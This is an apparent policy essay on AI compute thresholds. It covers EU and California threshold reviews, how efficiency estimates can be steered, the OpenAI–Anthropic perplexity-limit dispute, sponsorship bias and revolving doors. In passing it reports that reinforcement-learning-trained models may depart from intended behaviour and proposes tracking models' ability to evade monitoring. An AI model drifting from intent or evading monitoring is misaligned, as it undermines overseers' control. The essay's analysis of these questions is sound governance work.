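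An internal Commission document listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same document gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

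The Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026 and left the threshold at 10^25. On 16 November the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of recent technical developments, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Uuk's account of the meeting mentions no decision on the threshold.

### The public-interest case and the industrial case

The best public-interest argument for a higher threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models advance. Erben and colleagues' target of 10 to 20 models would also make the threshold rise in this way, and it would let a small regulator concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous.

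The argument depends on how many models are above the line, and counts differ. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) put the number at around 20 in February 2025, and MIRI gave about 30 for that year. The website Tech Jacks Solutions attributed a count of 12 in April 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. A month later, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30. The total is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month, so the two counts probably used different rules for which models to include. If 12 models are above the line, the threshold already does what Erben and colleagues recommend, but if more than 30 are, it is too low.

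The public-interest case against raising the threshold, and for lowering it, is based on algorithmic progress. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes techniques that increase capability while using less training compute, which could let developers stay below the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) makes a similar point about distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

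The table applies the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, to the period since the December 2023 deal.

| Purpose of the threshold | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the frontier | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Hold capability constant | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Figure in the Act | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

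The lobby paper called for raising the threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations by August 2025. That is almost exactly the level needed to keep pace with the frontier, but about 60 times the level that would have kept the threshold at a constant capability. We can therefore infer little from the figure about whether the request was made in good faith.

France and Germany made the industrial case on behalf of their own firms, arguing that heavy duties burden local companies as they catch up with the leaders. The lobby paper made an argument that sounds closer to the public-interest case, that 10^25 brings in less capable models than the legislators intended. But it also asked the Commission to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data, and to stop adding a modified model's extra compute to that of the original model when deciding whether the modified model crosses the threshold.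 Either change would have loosened the rules without raising the threshold, by putting some models back below it.

The two cases can support the same threshold but different safeguards. Someone worried mainly about public safety would want a way to cover dangerous models below a higher threshold. The Act provides one by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, because it could help with some steps towards a biological weapon.

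The Commission's list of priorities therefore matters, because it put reviewing the threshold ahead of developing the designation criteria that would make a higher threshold safer. LexisNexis cautions that low priority may not mean the Commission will leave the criteria until after 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold first, though, models between the old and new thresholds would lose their automatic scrutiny before the criteria were ready to replace it.

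### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies to a policy that has changed, and the EU threshold hasn't, so the charge of capture fails for now. The record already contains some of the evidence of motive, action and effect needed to support that charge if the Commission raised the threshold.

There is good evidence that France and Germany wanted relief for local firms and that CCIA Europe wanted less regulation for its members. But raising the threshold would not be the kind of capture Stigler described, because it would not keep rivals out. The leading models are now trained with about 10^27 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would not exempt them. It would exempt the leading companies' smaller models and help rivals that are further behind.

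There is also good evidence that the parties acted, mostly in unsurprising ways. As is ordinary in politics, governments sent papers to the Commission, a lobby group issued a press statement, and someone answered a consultation.

Erben and colleagues disclosed a less visible channel for company influence. AI companies publish so little about how they train their models that much of the study's guidance draws on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. The researchers had few alternatives, and their disclosure makes the work easier to judge. But it doesn't include the employees' names or claims, so outsiders can't tell which recommendations the conversations influenced. Company staff may have shaped the advice without the researchers noticing.

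The evidence is weakest on whether lobbying had any effect. The Commission took up the question after France and industry raised it, but Bengio and other experts also wanted an update, so we can't tell from the timing whether officials would have acted on the experts' advice alone. Industry lost at least one argument over the details, since the EU still counts compute used for synthetic data. The Omnibus proposal also left out the higher threshold that Big Tech's lobby group had asked for, although Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Armangau that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

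Outsiders can't learn from the public record what officials heard in private meetings, or why the Commission made no change in August 2025. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 in 2027, the decision would match what the industry wanted and could also match the Act's purpose. Outsiders could tell which of these explained the decision only if the Commission had published its purpose, its count of models and its drafts.

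### Who gains from delay

Keeping the threshold at 10^25 is also a decision, although nobody has to defend it. It puts duties on some models that are far behind the frontier and exempts efficient models that would have counted as advanced in 2023.

The delay did developers little harm until August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, so the threshold matters more to small companies. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover for a developer with €10 billion in turnover and 30 per cent for one with €50 million.

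Delay therefore hurts the smaller developers that France and Germany wanted to help. The largest companies may gain, both because their rivals have to meet the same duties with less money and because the regulator has too many models to supervise. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each model if the higher counts are right. There is no evidence that any large company has worked to keep the threshold where it is, and CCIA Europe asked for the opposite.

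There are also innocent explanations for the delay. The staff shortage that makes a low threshold hard to enforce also makes a review hard to carry out, and in October Uuk reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Companies that have prepared for one threshold may prefer it to a better one that changes every year. The Commission would also have to choose between two conflicting purposes, and any decision would disappoint someone.

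A regulator in this position may be tempted to leave the threshold unchanged and not pursue the smaller developers. That would give those developers most of the relief they wanted, but without a consultation, published reasons or any certainty that it would last. Testing for capture would also be harder than with a delegated act, because officials would decide case by case whom to pursue.

### California's first recommendation

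California will face similar pressures within weeks, because its Department of Technology's first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department has to advise the Legislature whether and how to update the state frontier AI law's definitions of "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", the last of which contains the 10^26 FLOP threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency revise the threshold directly, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), but the governor vetoed it.

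California's law settles a question the EU left open by directing the department to keep its definition of a frontier model aimed at the frontier of AI development. That is a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow. With leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a recommendation to raise it would be easy to justify even if no company had lobbied for it. A recommendation to lower it because algorithms had improved would need a different argument, probably that smaller models had become part of the frontier.

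The industrial case for a higher threshold is weaker in California than in Europe. California's revenue test already exempts start-ups from the heavier duties, so raising the threshold would do little for them. Most of the benefit would go to large companies that train models only a little above 10^26 FLOP. Reviewers would therefore have reason for some suspicion if anyone argued for a higher threshold mainly as a way to protect small firms.

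Outsiders may also see more of the lobbying. If the department publishes the signed responses to its consultation, anyone could compare what each company asked for with what the department recommended. Later lobbying of the Legislature would be harder to follow. If the Legislature does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, and the department has to make a new recommendation a year later.

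## How an estimate can be steered without a false statement

No instrument measures algorithmic efficiency directly, so a review body has to choose a performance measure, a baseline year, the size of the test runs and which stages of training to include. Competent people choose differently, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten. An adviser who wants a looser limit can therefore argue for the choices that produce one, using good reasons and accurate figures.

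### An 8.5-fold gap inside one published interval

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This widely cited estimate, made for Epoch AI, is based on more than 200 test results.

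Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and after two years its reviewers want to keep the cap at the same effective level. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every h months, the efficiency gain over 24 months is 2^(24/h), and the new cap is 10^25 FLOP divided by that gain.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain over two years | Adjusted cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | 3.0 × 10^24 |
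| 8 months | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 28-fold | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of about 8.5. A developer who wants the highest and a rival government that wants the lowest can both cite the same paper without misquoting it. Choosing a compromise also involves discretion. Averaging those two caps gives 1.7 × 10^24, but averaging the two efficiency gains and then dividing gives 6.4 × 10^23, and a chair could propose either without seeming to take a side.

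The interval also describes only the average rate up to 2023. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026. If compute requirements also fell twice as fast, the halving time would drop from 8 months to 4, and the two-year gain would be 64-fold. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling, which would put the adjusted cap between 6.7 × 10^23 and 2.0 × 10^22. This is only an illustration, because METR was estimating the pace of research at one company, and Anthropic did not let it publish the company's assessment of its own algorithmic breakthroughs.

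Mistakes about compute also distort the estimate. One Epoch AI method combines the trend in capability scores with data on training compute, then statistically splits the improvement between more compute and better software. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate many of them. If outsiders think a model took 10^26 FLOP to train when it took 2 × 10^25, they underestimate the model's training efficiency fivefold and credit compute with progress that came from better software.

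According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less, and said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Even so, the disclosure weakens any argument that relies on David Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for the leading models, including the argument for raising California's threshold to keep pace with them.

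McCandlish also said a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it trains more efficiently and many of its models fall below a threshold of 10^26. That counts in favour of Anthropic's sincerity, but he admitted the company can't see its competitors' training data.

### Baseline, benchmark, scale and stage of training

The choice of baseline period affects an estimate whenever progress changes speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found that the best score on it grew 90 per cent faster over two recent years than over the two years before, with the acceleration in April 2024. A reviewer who averaged all four years would get about three quarters of the recent rate. The reviewer could reasonably defend using either period, since a longer average may be more reliable but the old rate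 may no longer apply.

Another benchmark, METR's Time Horizon, measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Epoch AI reports that progress on it sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024, six months later than on the index and by less than half as much. Both results support the view that progress accelerated, but someone who wanted to minimise the change could cite only the Time Horizon result without making a false statement.

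The effect of scale is harder for outsiders to see, because some methods save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. His made-up numbers suppose that it is 1.1 times as efficient as the ordinary design at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. On those numbers, reviewers would lower a 10^25 FLOP cap to 9.1 × 10^24 if they relied on the small test and to 2.5 × 10^24 if they relied on the large one.

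Small tests are also the ones that people outside the companies can afford. A university group could measure the 1.1 carefully and report it honestly, and a developer that had privately measured the 4 could recommend the group's paper to the reviewers.

Researchers have found evidence that efficiency gains can depend heavily on the scale of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and the published literature on other innovations accounted for less than 100-fold. They then compared the transformer with the older recurrent networks it replaced at several scales, and found that its advantage grew with the size of the run. The switch to transformers accounted for most of the gain they could explain. Because no single number for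 the transformer's savings can be right at every scale, reviewers need measurements taken near the cap.

The last decision is whether to count gains made after pretraining, when a developer fine-tunes a model, trains it with rewards or gives it tools. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three colleagues expressed such gains as the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a 5-fold increase, and some more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run.

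A stage that uses only 1 per cent of the compute can have a large effect on capability, but a reviewer could leave it out as too small to matter. If a technique introduced at that stage during the review period improved capability as much as a 5-fold increase in compute, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP for that technique alone. Ho and colleagues tested how well models predicted text, so their 8-month halving time largely excludes such gains. A reviewer who used that figure without disclosing this would leave the gains out without anyone noticing.

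### What a biased adviser can communicate

"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from someone whose interests differ from the listener's. The adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker doesn't and can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check whether the message is true. Economists call this cheap talk. If the two want different decisions, the adviser can't credibly pass on exact information. The adviser can at best send a coarse message, which gets coarser as their interests diverge.

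We can apply this to the two-year review by placing the possible caps on a logarithmic scale from 0 (3.6 × 10^23) to 1 (3.0 × 10^24). The developer knows the right position, and the reviewers know only that every position is equally likely. The reviewers want the cap in the right position, but the developer wants it higher by b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the cap and the position it prefers.

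Suppose b is 0.1, so the developer always wants a cap 24 per cent higher than the right one. If the reviewers believed exact reports, the developer would report a figure 24 per cent too high. The reviewers would expect that and mark every report down, and the developer would then exaggerate further, until the reviewers could learn nothing from exact reports.

A vaguer message can still be credible. The developer reports only that the cap should be "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it, and the reviewers choose the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. At 0.3 the developer would like a cap of 0.4, which is halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by switching words. Below 0.3 it prefers the low cap and above 0.3 it prefers the high one, so it has no reason to lie.

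By the same reasoning, the greatest possible number of distinct messages for a bias b is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| b | How far above the right cap the developer wants to be | Most messages possible | Caps the reviewers would set (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 per cent | 3 | 4.1 × 10^23, 6.8 × 10^23 or 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 0.1 | 24 per cent | 2 | 4.9 × 10^23 or 1.4 × 10^24 |
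| 0.25 or more | 71 per cent or more | 1 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

With two messages, the reviewers would set the same cap of 1.4 × 10^24 whether the right one was 7 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24, so their cap could be too high or too low by a factor of about two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the developer's advice is useless to the reviewers.

In this model, the reviewers know the developer's bias and allow for it, so their caps are right on average but less precise. An adviser can push the average in its own favour only if the reviewers underestimate its bias or don't know about it. Real reviewers could easily miss or underestimate the bias of a scientist whose interest in the result is small or indirect.

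The model suggests that reviewers should prefer advisers with small biases, or consult advisers who disagree. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended it to two experts in "A Model of Expertise" (2001). They found that a second expert biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing, while one biased in the opposite direction always helps. Reviewers of a compute cap could therefore learn more from one developer and one rival state than from ten developers. Nobody has tested this theory on a compute review, though. It also assumes that claims can't be checked, which is too pessimistic where outsiders can repeat a measurement.

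### A dispute over the yardstick

In November and December 2026 two leading developers disagreed publicly about which measurement should decide how fast AI may advance. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the competitive disadvantage of publishing them. Under his proposal, each developer would promise not to pass a common limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

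Perplexity is another way of expressing test loss, a model's error in predicting unseen text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, or 3 bits in this example. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, where lower is better. Pachocki, the chief scientist, did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

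The measure doesn't run out of hard questions, and Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. He also compared OpenAI's published losses with capability scores, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reproduces the comparison.

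| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's comparison also involves a choice of measure, since its capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index has sizeable margins of error, with Epoch AI giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 and an interval of roughly 151.5 to 158.4. A margin like that could account for the 3-point difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, but not the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, so his main point still holds.

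*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on OpenAI's own curve than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, whose gains came from its size. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers had largely turned to reinforcement learning. Pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3. A review that relied on loss would have found almost no progress until late 2025 and rapid progress after that.

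The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer can make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), he thinks avoiding a limit this way would cost almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

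Less obvious changes, such as switching tokenizers, could be innocent. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and developers divide text differently. Suppose a model needs 900 bits to predict a passage. If its tokenizer cuts the passage into 300 tokens, the loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8. If the tokenizer produces 250 longer tokens, the loss is 3.6 bits per token and the perplexity is about 12, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but someone has to require it.

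Larsen and colleagues, who study AI forecasting and policy, note that it isn't always clear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or train on data that happens to worsen the score. The researchers would want competent auditors to examine the training methods and data.

Each developer also measures itself on its own private data. Kaplan notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are in different units, so people can compare their shapes but not their heights. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Until someone does, a developer approaching a limit would be assessing itself.

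The third drawback is that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier, because models trained that way may be more likely to depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds that developers could also use the delay to find better ways of training. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that a company could apply at once if it broke the limit or the limit were relaxed.

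In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tested on 30 November how much progress a perplexity limit would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each one's pretrained version on recent web text, code and other material that none of the models could have seen in training, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula that predicted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date.

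At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Progress after pretraining therefore accounted for about 52 per cent of the trend, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent, so a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that this result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed them to put all their effort into later stages. In that case the limit would probably slow progress by less than half.

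Another criticism of OpenAI's curve is that testing on computer code favours recent models, because developers now train them more heavily on code. In Ivanov's test, changing the mixture of text made little difference to the result. But this was one analysis of 19 models, and he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine.

Neither company's position is obviously self-serving. OpenAI proposed a limit on pretraining just as its pretraining was improving fast, and Anthropic argued for covering more of what developers do. Kaplan suggested tracking capability after all training, the ability of models to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research, with auditors inside the companies. But a combined capability score would bring back the problem of choosing benchmarks, because someone would have to choose and weight its components. Larsen and colleagues would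 still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki has not named one.

### How funding shifts results

Medicine has much better evidence than AI on how a sponsor's interests affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review of 75 papers on drug and medical device studies. It found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 per cent interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If half of the independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

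The sponsored studies were not noticeably worse on the usual checks of research quality, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so those checks couldn't explain the difference. Some of the difference may be harmless, because a company is more likely to pay for a large trial when it already expects the product to work. But sponsors also decide which rival treatment to compare theirs with, at what dose, and what to measure.

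Comparisons of antipsychotic drugs show how much these decisions can matter. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined manufacturer-funded trials that tested newer antipsychotics directly against each other, and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of them. The paper's title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. Those three results can't all be true of the drugs in general, but each could be accurate for a trial whose design favoured one of the drugs.

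AI research has had its own dispute about undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept private so that developers could not train on them. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the problems. The funding became public on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25 per cent, far above any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only afterwards.

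In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI said that OpenAI could see the problems and most of the solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not have. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement.

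In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power for each answer, better supporting software, or a different set of the problems. Any of these would make both scores accurate. In a threshold review, though, a difference that large could considerably change an estimate of algorithmic progress, and the company that paid for the test would have chosen the conditions for the higher score.

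We can't tell from the Cochrane figures how large such an effect would be for AI, but they suggest that a reviewer who checks only whether a company's study was carried out properly will miss much of it. It would be more useful to ask who chose the benchmark, the model version and the amount of computing power, and whether they did so before seeing any results.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

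Governments have argued at length before about a numerical limit that one side could measure only indirectly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. American scientists estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded in other countries.

They used a formula of roughly this form:

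magnitude = a + 0.75 × log10(yield)

The constant a depends on the rock. Hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbed much of the wave energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan let more of it through. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a larger signal than one of the same size in Nevada. The Americans knew the exact yields of their own tests but not of Soviet ones, so they could calibrate the formula properly only for Nevada.

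If the difference between the two sites were 0.35 magnitude units, about the size many seismologists came to accept, analysts who ignored it would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 440 kilotons. Analysts who corrected for a difference of only 0.2 would still estimate about 240 kilotons and report a violation. The measured magnitude would be correct in both cases.

Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1982) that Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty's limit once analysts made the right correction. In January 1984 the Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. High estimates were useful to officials who opposed further limits on testing. That doesn't show that anyone adjusted the science to suit them, because the evidence was uncertain and the administration said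 so.

In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing the limit. That year each government also measured an explosion at the other's test site, using instruments close to the blast. The treaty came into force in December 1990 with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurements.

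Reviewers of a compute cap would face a similar calibration problem. An algorithmic efficiency figure from one developer, or from small training runs, may not apply to another developer or to runs near the cap. The missing calibration has to come from the developer whose limit depends on it.

Joint measurement would help less with compute than with explosions, where better instruments bring both sides closer to the true yield. Algorithmic efficiency has no single true value until people agree on what performance means, so two governments could run the same tests together, get identical results and still propose caps several times apart. They would need to agree on a measure of performance before either knew which measure favored it.

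## Revolving doors and conflict-of-interest rules

The people best able to choose the measure of performance often have ties to the developers. An official who used to work for a developer may still share its outlook, have friends there or own its shares, and an official who hopes to work for one may avoid offending it. These ties come from the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator or expert panel and the organisations it oversees. An outside expert may rely on a developer for research money, computing power or consulting fees without changing jobs, and the drug trials described earlier suggest that this kind of tie can also affect results.

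A rule against one kind of financial tie to AI developers may not prevent others. If a review panel bars anyone with a current developer contract, its members can still join a developer the following year. If it also bars that, they may still own shares in one.

### Few people can judge a large training run

Small experiments can miss much of the compute a method saves, so a reviewer estimating efficiency near a cap needs to understand training runs that cost many millions of dollars. Most people with direct experience of such runs gained it at the companies that a cap would bind.

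An executive at an American advocacy group told Wei and colleagues that AI resembled the nuclear energy industry of the 1950s. The executive saw few credible AI policy leaders who had no ties to industry and would not want a job there after working in government. An expert at a think tank expected the revolving door to grow once rules took effect, perhaps to the scale of the defence sector, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interpreted one line of law. Two other interviewees thought the revolving door was not yet a major issue.

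Companies can also pay for people to work inside government. One interviewee said that some government posts have no budget or depend on outside funding, which companies can provide. The companies may simply want rules that work. But a former congressional staffer thought that extra technical staff sometimes made an office less likely to adopt the most extreme forms of regulation, which could make the rules better or weaker.

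Higher pay draws people from government to AI companies. In 2025 the British government's AI institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, while Meta was reportedly offering a few AI researchers packages worth tens of millions of dollars.

The shortage of experts varies by subject. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on the AI Act, says in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) that the EU's call for a panel of AI scientists attracted hundreds of applicants. Many of them could probably test a finished model, but far fewer people can estimate how much compute a developer would need to train it again with this year's methods.

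### How the prospect of a job affects officials

The US patent office provides unusually good evidence that officials favour possible employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally granted 60 out of 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 out of 100 from a future employer.

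An examiner might have joined a firm because it filed good applications. But the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, which makes it hard for examiners to pick the strong ones. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse.

The examiners also favoured firms that they might have hoped to join. Their grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. They also favoured firms in the area around their old university, where many of them later found work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring. This pattern does not require a secret bargain, and Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that social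 norms or an unspoken understanding would also produce it.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found evidence against the idea that bank regulators trade leniency for industry jobs. It used the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American regulators, covering 25 years, to compare job moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. If regulators had been making that trade, fewer should have moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, but more did.

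*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) suggests that regulators were learning complicated rules and then selling that knowledge to banks, which it calls "regulatory schooling". On this theory, the revolving door encourages officials to write rules that are too complex rather than too weak. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is limited because it had only rough measures of how strict each regulator was. It also studied overall staff movements, so it could have missed an official who favoured one bank.

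Job prospects may even make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of roughly 300 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those who later joined law firms that defended companies against the SEC had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. But the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Two studies of credit rating analysts, which Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise, found a small bias towards companies the analysts later joined, about a tenth of the normal variation in ratings. One of them, by Elisabeth Kempf, also found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

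These results may be compatible, since an official can gain a reputation for skill by being strict in general while being lenient towards one likely employer. Patent examiners could do this easily because they decided each application separately and with little supervision. A reviewer of a compute cap couldn't help one developer without loosening the limit for all of them, and many people would scrutinise the result. The schooling effect seems at least as likely here, since a reviewer could design a measure of efficiency so complicated that developers would need to hire the reviewer.

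No one could repeat the patent study with threshold reviews. The researchers could detect a difference of about 15 per cent because they had a million decisions to compare, whereas a threshold review produces at most one decision a year.

### Moves between government and AI companies

Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, the former French digital minister who advised Mistral during the EU negotiations. He held office from March 2019 to May 2022 and set up his own company that July, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). The HATVP oversees the ethics of French public officials. Fortune (2025) dates Mistral's launch to early 2023. O's biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, describes him as a non-executive co-founder of Mistral and a member of France's national committee of AI experts.

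The authority had barred O from lobbying or owning shares in technology companies for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*, but press reports said he had bought shares in Mistral. In parliament, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the AI Act, PYMNTS reported.

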